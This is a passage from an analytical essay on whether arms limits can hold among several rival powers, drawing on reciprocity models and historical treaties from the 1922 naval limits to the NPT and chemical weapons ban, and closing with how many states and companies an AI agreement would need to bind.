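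Other proposals avoid or postpone the question of numbers. Brookings recommends political benchmarks that discourage large increases, and exchanges of data on forces and plans. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, wants a binding treaty between the United States and Russia that provides for inspections and information but not numerical limits. The Arms Control Association calls for all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would fix China at about a sixth of the American total, and China has shown no interest in stopping there.

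In the nearer term, ECFR suggests that each of the three powers warn the others before launching certain missiles or space rockets. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China do not. China voluntarily gave the United States advance notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notification works as well among three states as between two, because no one has to decide how many weapons each is entitled to.

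## Why restraint is harder to sustain among many

Three nuclear powers might agree on limits even though they cannot all match their rivals' combined forces. They would then have to enforce the terms themselves, because no court could. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on reciprocity, each threatening to resume building weapons if the other cheated. Their treaties made this possible by allowing withdrawal. Either party could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal* (2018) explains that an American president could decide to withdraw without asking Congress.

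Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that answering a treaty violation in kind usually means formal withdrawal, which ends the whole agreement. Replacing it requires long negotiations and perhaps a Senate vote. The superpowers therefore had good reason to look for milder responses first.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise doubts about compliance. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years came from Washington and concerned grey areas in the text. The two sides dealt with these by writing agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode". Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes the commission as particularly active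 under President Carter. During President Reagan's first term, Washington gave it a much smaller role, and press accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder.

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, because one deep inland could also help guide interceptors. General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the commission, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Soviet officials answered that it was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because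 its antenna faced the interior.

Many Americans wanted to leave the treaty in response. The United States stayed in, but refused to conclude a new strategic weapons treaty, which Gorbachev wanted, until the Soviets tore the radar down. Construction stopped in October 1988, and the Soviets tried offering to make the station a space research centre or give it an international staff. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, in September 1989 that the station was an early-warning radar, sited there for convenience and to save money, and that his government would dismantle it. He also admitted publicly that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

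Reciprocity worked here, but it took six years, and the commission did not settle the dispute. Washington got its way by withholding a different agreement that Moscow wanted. It could wait because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no sudden advantage. Egel and Vaynman argue from this case that cheating need not end a treaty or prevent the next one, since the two governments signed the INF Treaty while the dispute was still open. They say the same of Soviet violations of SALT II, but that example is less convincing because Washington stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986.

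### China and the end of the INF Treaty

In December 2017 the Trump administration set out a strategy for bringing Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty, which banned Russia's 9M729 missile. But on 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He said Russia had violated it for years, and that the United States would have to develop such weapons too "unless Russia comes to us and China comes to us" and all of them agreed to stop, according to RFE/RL (2018). China had never joined the treaty. By then it had deployed large numbers of missiles with ranges the treaty banned for the United States and Russia, as Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* notes.

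There is good evidence that these missiles influenced the decision. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had argued as early as 2011 for leaving the treaty to counter China, before any American concern about Russian compliance had surfaced. *Chinese missile build-up has also strained US-Russia nuclear arms pact* (Hellman, 2018) describes nearly a year of appeals from senior military leaders to confront China's missile programme, and quotes Trump as saying that his reasons included China. Not everyone in the Pentagon thought the treaty was an obstacle. Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty* reports that General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that the United States could already strike targets in China from aircraft and ships, which the treaty allowed.

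The United States did not mention China in its official grounds for leaving the treaty. The White House announced that the United States would suspend its obligations and leave in six months unless Russia destroyed its illegal missiles. Beijing regretted the decision but wanted no part in the discussion because it was not a party to the treaty, according to Rising Powers Initiative's *Policy Alert #176* (2018).

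Without the Russian violation, Washington would have found it much harder to justify leaving the INF Treaty. But leaving is supposed to hurt both sides, so that both prefer to fix the problem. By 2018 part of the American government expected to gain from leaving, because it wanted to deploy the banned missiles in Asia to counter China, which the treaty did not bind. China had therefore weakened the treaty without violating it, and Moscow had less reason to think that returning to compliance would save it for long.

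### More states can mean a stronger threat

This does not show that reciprocity always fails among more than two rivals. Suppose that in each period a state either restrains itself or arms. Restraint lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises every other state's by 4. If any state arms, the deal ends and every state gets 0 from then on. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period.

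With two states, each gets 4 − 3 = 1 in every period of the deal. A state that cheats gets 4 once and then nothing. Restraint for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ), so a state complies only if δ is at least 0.75. With three states, each gets 8 − 3 = 5 a period, and a cheat gets 8 once. Each state now complies if δ is at least 0.375. For *N* states the condition is

δ ≥ 3 ÷ [4 × (*N* − 1)].

In this example, restraint is easier to sustain in a larger group because a state that cheats loses the restraint of every other member. This assumes each additional state's restraint is worth the full 4 to each of the others. If there were three states and each one's restraint were worth only 2 to each of the others, the requirement would return to 0.75.

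The example also shows how a state outside the treaty can undermine it. If that state's missiles make one of the two members lose 3.6 rather than 3 by restraining itself, that member complies only if δ is at least 0.9. If the loss exceeds 4, the member is better off without the treaty even if its partner never cheats.

### When the victims would rather forgive

Ending the deal for good is not a very believable threat, because after a breach every state would do better by restarting the deal than by getting 0 forever, and their diplomats could meet to arrange it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) therefore asks which punishments the other states would still want to carry out after talking it over. The best candidate is a rule called Getting-Even, under which a state that armed for one period must restrain itself for one period while the others arm,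 and then the deal resumes.

With two states, the victim of a violation gets 4 during the punishment, when only the violator restrains itself. It would get only 1 by forgiving the violator and resuming the deal at once, so it will insist on the punishment. With three states, each of the two victims still gets 4 from the violator's restraint but loses the benefit of the other victim's restraint. Each would get 5 if all three resumed the deal immediately, so both victims prefer to forgive, and a state that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

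Under Barrett's assumptions no other punishment does better, so in this example a full agreement can enforce itself between two states but not among three. The number of states that can sustain a full agreement depends on how much they gain from it. If each state still lost 3 by showing restraint but gave every other state only 2, a victim in a group of three would get 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving, so the threat to punish would be credible. But each state would also gain only 1 from the deal instead of 5. In one of Barrett's examples, an agreement can hold among as many as 150 countries, but he finds in general that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

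Barrett also considers governments that always keep their promises but are free not to make any. With the original numbers, two of the three states sign and get 1 each, while the third stays out and gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get by joining. China's position outside the INF Treaty was something like this, although in 1987 China had few missiles of the kind the treaty banned and was not the signatories' main concern.

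The states in Barrett's model are identical, and a punishment hurts all of them equally. If the two victims could withdraw their restraint from the violator alone, each would keep the 4 it gets from the other victim and have at least 5 while punishing, so it would have no reason to forgive early. Some responses can be directed at the violator alone. Egel and Vaynman note, for example, that the Iran nuclear deal let other parties restore sanctions on Iran without leaving the agreement. Similarly, an American intermediate-range missile in Poland cannot reach Beijing. But a long-range warhead that the United States deploys in answer to Russia can be aimed at China instead.

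### Recognising cheats and reaching agreement

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye describes how punishing one member of a group can harm the others. If one of twenty prisoners confesses, the others can punish him next time only by confessing too, which harms all twenty. The alliances of 1914 had the same effect, since retaliating against one member meant retaliating against its partners.

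Oye adds that a larger group is more likely to include a government that cannot tell cheating from compliance, is too weak at home to respond, or cares little about the future. Bargaining also becomes harder. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to find terms both could accept, whereas in 1914 it was hard even to identify which states mattered and what each wanted.

The table gives numbers for some of this, using the costs and benefits from the first example and assuming that each state independently has a 5 percent chance each year of triggering a false alarm about its compliance.

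| States | Pairs of states | Lowest δ at which states comply, with no false alarms | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Average wait for the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 10 percent | 10 years |
| 3 | 3 | 0.375 | 14 percent | 7 years |
| 5 | 10 | 0.19 | 23 percent | 4.4 years |
| 9 | 36 | 0.09 | 37 percent | 2.7 years |

If every false alarm ended the deal, five states would still want to comply, because the lowest δ would rise only from 0.19 to 0.24. But their deal would last less than half as long as a deal between two. A consultative commission can matter more than the number of members. If one cleared up nine false alarms in ten, nine states would go almost 23 years on average before an alarm ended their deal, more than twice as long as two states without a commission. But a commission cannot do much about a real violation, as the Krasnoyarsk case showed,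 and nine governments might find it harder than two to agree on what the evidence showed.

With several rivals, it may also be unclear whom a move is aimed at. *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence* (Astorino-Courtois, 2021), a study for the US military command responsible for nuclear weapons, finds that a third major power leaves the basic logic of deterrence unchanged but creates several kinds of conflict where there used to be one. In a crisis over Taiwan, Russia might stay out, watch for an opportunity, start a separate confrontation in Ukraine, or coordinate with China. The study warns that if American planners assume all three countries are always in conflict, they may respond to a harmless move as if it were the start of an attack and cause the escalation they fear. A government that misreads a rival's new missiles this way might abandon a treaty the rival had kept.

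The number of pairs somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of bargaining, because nine states can sign one agreement instead of 36 bilateral ones. Egel and Vaynman distinguish such general commitments, which they call diffuse reciprocity, from the direct exchange of concessions between particular rivals. They think the United States, Russia and China are few enough to exchange concessions directly, but they expect trouble because Russia and China differ in their capabilities and relations with Washington, and terms that suit two of the three may be unacceptable to the third.

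Oye suggests that states that cannot agree in a large group should try a smaller one. A smaller group usually reduces the gains, and it works better for some problems than for others. A government can open its market to one country and keep it closed to the rest, but an embargo on military technology can fail if a single supplier stays out. An arms treaty is more like the embargo when a country outside the treaty has weapons that threaten its members, as China's missiles came to threaten American forces in Asia.

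### The dispute over two powers and many

Scholars debated the effects of having more major powers long before China became a third nuclear competitor, though they were mostly concerned with war rather than treaties. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz argued that two dominant powers keep the peace better than several. Each superpower could deter the other and restrain its own allies, as the United States restrained Britain and France over Suez in 1956. With more powers, governments have to divide their attention and are more likely to miscalculate. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) similarly argued that as the number of states grows, it becomes harder to compare their strength and to judge whether their coalitions will hold together.

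Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion, expecting wars to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. With more partners available, a state that opposes another on one question may need its support on the next, which discourages all-out conflict. They also argued that a government with several rivals to watch is less likely to fixate on one. However, the notes in *Deutsch and Singer* (2008) quote their view that even systems of many powers destroy themselves in the long run, although tight two-power systems are much less stable. They hoped that a gradual shift to more powers, with the spread of nuclear weapons under control, would allow time to find a better basis for order.

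Neither side has much evidence that applies to the present case. The Cold War is one example of a contest between two nuclear powers, and its peace may owe more to the weapons than to the number of powers. Motin writes that the modern era has no example of a system with exactly three great powers, which helps explain why scholars have paid little attention to such systems. Scholars also disagree about whether there are three great powers now. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* also considers the growth of middle powers and describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity".

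Governments may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that this concern can prevent cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose each government cares only about how its own gain compares with the average gain of its rivals. If a deal gives one state 5 and another 6, and they are the only two states, the first will refuse. If a third state gains nothing, the average gain of the first state's rivals is only 3, so the first state will accept.

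By this reasoning, cooperation should be easier among several powers than between two, but only if those who cooperate keep the gains to themselves, as they might in a trade deal. Arms restraint also benefits outsiders. In the first example, if two of three states restrain themselves, they gain 1 each while the third gains 8, so both fall behind it. An American government worried about relative gains would have had more reason to object to the INF Treaty because of China, even if the treaty still served it well against Russia. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) disputes Snidal's finding on other grounds, arguing that concern about relative gains can still prevent cooperation under many conditions if governments compare gains in percentage terms and the number of states grows because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union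 did.

### What states have to believe

Limits do not depend on goodwill between rivals. Egel and Vaynman note that the INF Treaty came out of a tense period and SALT I out of a relaxed one. If competition among several powers erodes any trust that matters, it is the belief that someone will respond to cheating. In the first example, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that a state that cheats expects each of the others, with some probability, to end its restraint towards the cheater. With two states, that probability must be at least 83 percent for restraint to be the better choice. With three, it need only be 42 percent for each of the other two, and with five, 21 percent for each of the other four. In a larger group, confidence in any one government's response can therefore be much lower before cheating becomes the better choice.

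In Barrett's model, the compliant states all have the same reason to forgive a violation, so the chance that any of them responds could be close to zero. Trust may therefore be harder to sustain among several rivals, because a state may come to expect that nobody will punish cheating. Punishment would also hurt the states that complied, and they have too much to lose by risking the deal. Doubts about who cheated make this problem worse, as does a powerful state outside the agreement. The argument has little force where violations are easy to see and the other states can respond to the violator alone.

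It is hard to threaten one rival with long-range nuclear weapons without also threatening others, which supports the argument that restraint is harder to sustain among many. But mutual vulnerability weakens that argument. If China is confident that enough of its own weapons would survive an attack, a few hundred more American warheads deployed in response to Russian cheating would do little to reduce its security. Washington could then threaten that response without expecting China to abandon its restraint too.

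## Arms agreements among more than two states

Models of reciprocity leave open whether several rivals can keep limits on their arms, because the answer depends heavily on who can punish a violation and what they would lose by doing so. But groups of states have signed such limits. Five great powers restricted their battleships in 1922, and later treaties on nuclear tests, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons each gained more than a hundred member states.

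### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of each signatory's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). With a few exceptions, signatories could not start building new ones for ten years. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

| | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Compared with the United States | Compared with the other four combined |
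|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100 percent | 44.1 percent |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100 percent | 44.1 percent |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60 percent | 22.5 percent |
| France | 175,000 | 33 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 percent | 11.4 percent |

Before the First World War, Britain tried to keep a navy as large as the next two combined, a standard that only one country can meet. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it settled for equality with the United States, and none of the five signatories had a fleet close to the size of the other four combined. They could accept this because none expected to fight all the others at once, and because a fleet loses strength when it fights far from its bases.

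Japan accepted 60 percent of the American total because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought it would lose a building race against a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the Americans knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent while its delegates were still asking for 70.

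The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and journalists could watch, so other countries had time to respond. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view in 1932 that there was "no real doubt as to the facts" about numbers of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, and several Japanese cruisers did exceed their limit, but the Admiralty thought a large excess would soon be discovered.

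The great powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Allied inspectors had checked such forces in defeated Germany, so inspection was possible, but the victors would not accept similar visits themselves. The transparency–security trade-off arose again, as American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The number of great powers was much the same in both sets of talks, so it cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. However, the talks on armies had to deal with Germany, which would have made them difficult even without the inspection problem.

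Once the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, the rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty restricted the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, those two and Japan capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused to join that part. The three therefore added an "escalator clause", which allowed any of them to exceed its limits if an outside country's shipbuilding threatened it, and allowed the other two to raise theirs in proportion. The INF Treaty had no similar clause when China's missiles began to worry the United States.

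Many Japanese naval officers believed that Japan needed 70 percent of American naval strength to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, and nationalists called it a surrender. Later that year, a gunman shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted it. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and demanded an equal ceiling. When the other powers refused, Japan walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

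Japan then built the two largest battleships ever and hid them behind screens so well that the US Navy badly underestimated their size. So even battleships were easy to check only while their owners made little effort to hide them.

The capital-ship limits lasted almost 15 years. They ended because Japan, one of the three strongest members, no longer accepted its rank, and the American threat that had once persuaded it to accept that rank had weakened. During the 1920s and early 1930s the United States did not build up to its treaty limits, so Japanese officers had less reason to fear an American response. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for over a decade, though spending on other arms continued.

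### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty had three original parties, but the bargain was mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both wanted to stop the radioactive fallout that was alarming their populations, and to make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb. Neither had to stop testing, because the ban did not cover underground explosions. Most other states joined, and many gave up nothing because they had no weapons to test.

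Each party could check the others with aircraft that collected radioactive dust, with seismographs, and later with satellites. An explosion in the open air is hard to hide, though it can be hard to tell who set it off. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel thought it probably was not one, but many specialists still suspect it was an Israeli test.

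France and China refused to sign. Both were still developing weapons that the other three had already tested, so the same rule would have held them back far more. President Kennedy had his negotiator, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, when it moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice.

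The two holdouts defeated part of the treaty's purpose by building thermonuclear weapons and continuing to produce fallout. But their tests gave the superpowers little reason to leave the treaty, which is still in force. Both superpowers could keep improving their weapons through underground tests and had far larger arsenals than either holdout.

### Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is more openly unequal. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they receive help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, more than thirty states have explored building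 a bomb, but only four besides the recognised five now have one.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models how the superpowers brought so many states into such a bargain. Each state has a local rival. If the state gives up the bomb and its rival does not, it loses *z*. Building the bomb costs *c*. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The state will join if

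*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The condition is the same if the rival joins too, because a state that stayed out could then gain *z* by being the only one with the bomb.

Suppose that *c* is 1, and that the reward and penalty that apply to every state are together worth 2. Any state with a *z* of 3 or less will join. A state with a *z* of 6 needs another 3, which the superpowers may think worth offering. A state with a *z* of 12 needs another 9, which may be more than its membership is worth to them. Offering every state enough to win over the most reluctant would be wasteful, so the superpowers do better with one modest treaty for all and private deals for some.

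The record fits this pattern fairly well. Mexico, Peru and Senegal, which had little use for a bomb, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, but dropped the plan after the United States threatened to cut off nuclear fuel and promised to keep its troops there. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa waited decades to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons.

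The superpowers also had to persuade each state that its rivals would be bound. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them.

### Safeguards and North Korea's exit

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check members' nuclear accounts. They have their widest powers in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol of 1997. The agency cannot punish violators itself. Its 35-member board can refer them to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force, as Wasil and colleagues explain.

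In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work that the inspectors had missed. The inspectors then found Iran in violation, and years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Russia and China helped negotiate the deal, which showed that several great powers could still enforce the rules together. The United States left the deal in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits.

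North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its declaration did not match their measurements. The next year North Korea announced it would leave, then suspended the decision. It withdrew in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice, so a state can acquire much of the technology as a member and build the weapon afterwards. The other members have never formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, so some sources list 190 parties to the treaty and others 191.

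North Korea's nuclear weapons threaten South Korea and Japan far more than they threaten distant countries such as Peru. South Korea and Japan could probably build their own, but neither has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most likely reason is American protection, so the survival of this worldwide treaty depends partly on the United States' bilateral alliances with the two countries.

### Collusion between the superpowers

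Verdier treats the superpowers as a single actor and does not explain why they cooperated. Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain that most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, while others see it as a cartel that forces the weak to comply. Coe and Vaynman think both accounts are needed. A few states would acquire nuclear weapons even if everyone else abstained, so someone has to coerce them, but the superpowers can only manage this if most states comply willingly.

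The two superpowers also have to act together. If Washington pressed its allies to stay non-nuclear while Moscow armed its own, the United States would bear the burden of a rule that helped its rival. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, describe how bad experiences with nuclear allies made both governments willing to do their share. France became harder for Washington to manage after it had its own bomb, and China had fallen out with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory against records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the NPT has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to some earlier studies.

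In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their explanation of the motive. He thinks the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because the Soviet Union was gaining parity and each could now destroy the other. The United States could no longer risk sharing control of its weapons with allies who might start a war. He also thinks Moscow's main worry was West Germany rather than China.

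The disagreement matters for a world with three major nuclear powers. If the motive was mutual vulnerability, China should increasingly share it as its arsenal grows, but if it was trouble with allies, China has less reason to help, because its only formal ally, North Korea, already has the bomb. Macdonald asks whether rising powers such as China will want to collude with Washington at all. *Durable institution under fire?* predicts that several great powers will find it harder to enforce the treaty and adapt its rules, though they might give smaller states a fairer hearing.

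### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT review the treaty roughly every five years. The 2026 conference opened in New York in late April and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his eight-page draft to the members because he saw that they would not all accept it. He said one very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks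 on its nuclear sites. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States bombed some of those sites in June 2025 and that Iran has not let inspectors return to them.

Negotiators had already cut much of the text's substance while trying to reach agreement. By the last day, the text no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or directly called on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

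A document that needs everyone's consent is easy to block. If each of the 130 states that attended had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, they would all agree about 27 percent of the time, while five such states would agree about 95 percent of the time. In practice, the objections came from a few governments with specific disputes. Russia blocked the 2022 document over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

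Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because a regional dispute caused each of the three failures. Shifting the focus away from these disputes might allow a conference to produce a document, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Viet also reported difficulties with more than one part of the text.

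The treaty still binds its members, whether or not they can agree on a statement about it. The failure is stronger evidence that they cannot adapt the treaty together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* blames growing competition between the great powers for eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation depended on. The conference only partly fits that account, because its worst dispute was between the United States and Iran and would probably have arisen even if there were still only two superpowers.

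### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places the same obligations on every member. None may develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and members that had them had to destroy them. Talks had gone on for two decades before the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned by far the largest stocks, agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The convention now has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt has refused to join as long as Israel stays outside the NPT.

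Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched countries destroy their declared stocks. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The inspectors also visit private industry. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare them through their governments, and the rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses. In a typical year before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits to the roughly 5,000 declared plants. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors visited riskier plants more often. A company may cover equipment unrelated to the visit, provided it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

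A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, anywhere on that member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A mistaken accuser would look foolish and might face a demand for an inspection in return, and each member could hope that another would take the risk.

Syria is the best-documented violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces still used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the international team that had found Syria responsible. In 2018 the convention's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they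 suspended Syria's voting rights. The NPT review conference, which works by consensus, has no comparable way to overrule an objector.

Britain accuses Russia of violating the ban on chemical weapons by carrying out the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its entire stockpile. Russia denies responsibility. A murder takes only a few grams of nerve agent, and inspectors who count declared stocks can easily miss that amount.

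Chemical weapons inspections are still worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has very wide membership but no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. Large chemical arsenals have been eliminated under inspection, though small stocks remain and attacks still occasionally occur. Other members have not rearmed in response to these violations, probably because chemical weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped army and the great powers have better ways to deter an attack.

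### Comparing the four treaties

| | Leading states | Unequal terms | Checking | Damage from one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | The United States and Britain | Yes, by fixed ratios | Easy for battleships, from outside | Severe if it was one of the largest navies |
| 1963 test ban | The United States and the Soviet Union, with Britain | Same rule, but costlier for newcomers | Fairly easy, from outside | Small for the superpowers |
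| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Yes, by permanent classes | Needs inspectors, who can miss secret sites | Mostly regional |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | No | Needs inspectors in private industry | Grave for victims, small for the balance of power |

All four treaties began with a pair of leading states that wanted roughly the same thing. The pair could reward other states for joining, threaten those that held back, or make the agreement worth joining by restraining themselves. A bilateral bargain often came first, which supports part of the claim about two rivals. But in 1922 the leading pair were former wartime allies rather than mortal enemies, and they faced three other substantial navies. Two states can therefore lead in a multipolar world, as long as enough of the other strong states will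 follow them.

Most members of the NPT have accepted unequal terms for decades, usually because they did not want the bomb, had an ally's protection, or cared more about stopping a neighbour from getting it. But the people who came to run Japan's navy found their country's lower status under the interwar naval treaties intolerable. Ambition probably explains the difference. A state that hopes to dominate its region will resent a low limit on its weapons more than one that mainly wants to be left alone, and China today fits the second description less well than Sweden did in 1963.

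Ease of checking influenced what the states limited, but it does not explain how long the limits lasted. The naval treaty was the easiest of the four to check, except perhaps for the test ban, yet it is the only one that has ended. The danger a holdout posed to the other members seems to matter more. The strongest members could keep their promises at little extra risk when France and China tested bombs or Syria used sarin, but the United States and Britain could not safely keep theirs once Japan left the naval treaties.

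These four treaties are a small sample that excludes cases in which states failed to reach agreement. Only the naval treaty limited the main weapons of several great powers that might have fought one another, so it is the most relevant to limits among three nuclear powers. Its five members accepted unequal limits and largely kept them for over a decade, which shows that multipolarity does not rule out arms control. Perry World House (2026) doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and the naval case gives some support to that doubt. If three great powers limit the weapons they would use against each other, the departure of any one of them may be enough to end the agreement, whereas a treaty with 190 members can survive the loss of a small one.

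## How many parties an AI agreement would have to bind

The naval limits of the 1920s ended when one of the strongest signatories left, while the test ban of 1963 survived two holdouts that posed little threat to its leading members. An AI agreement would likewise have to bind anyone who could soon build what the others had given up, but it could do without everyone else, at least at first. That could mean two parties or many, depending on what one counts.

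### Counting the contestants

In computing power, AI is mainly a contest between the United States and China. All other countries together had only a tenth of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' sample of large AI systems from March 2025. Models are similarly concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe.

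Counting companies gives a larger number of parties. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) develop leading models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu compete with one another and with the American companies. A survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects are likely to have the chips that a leading model now requires.

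Open-weight models add competitors that nobody can count. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A company may also have a stronger unreleased model, which would make its real lead longer.

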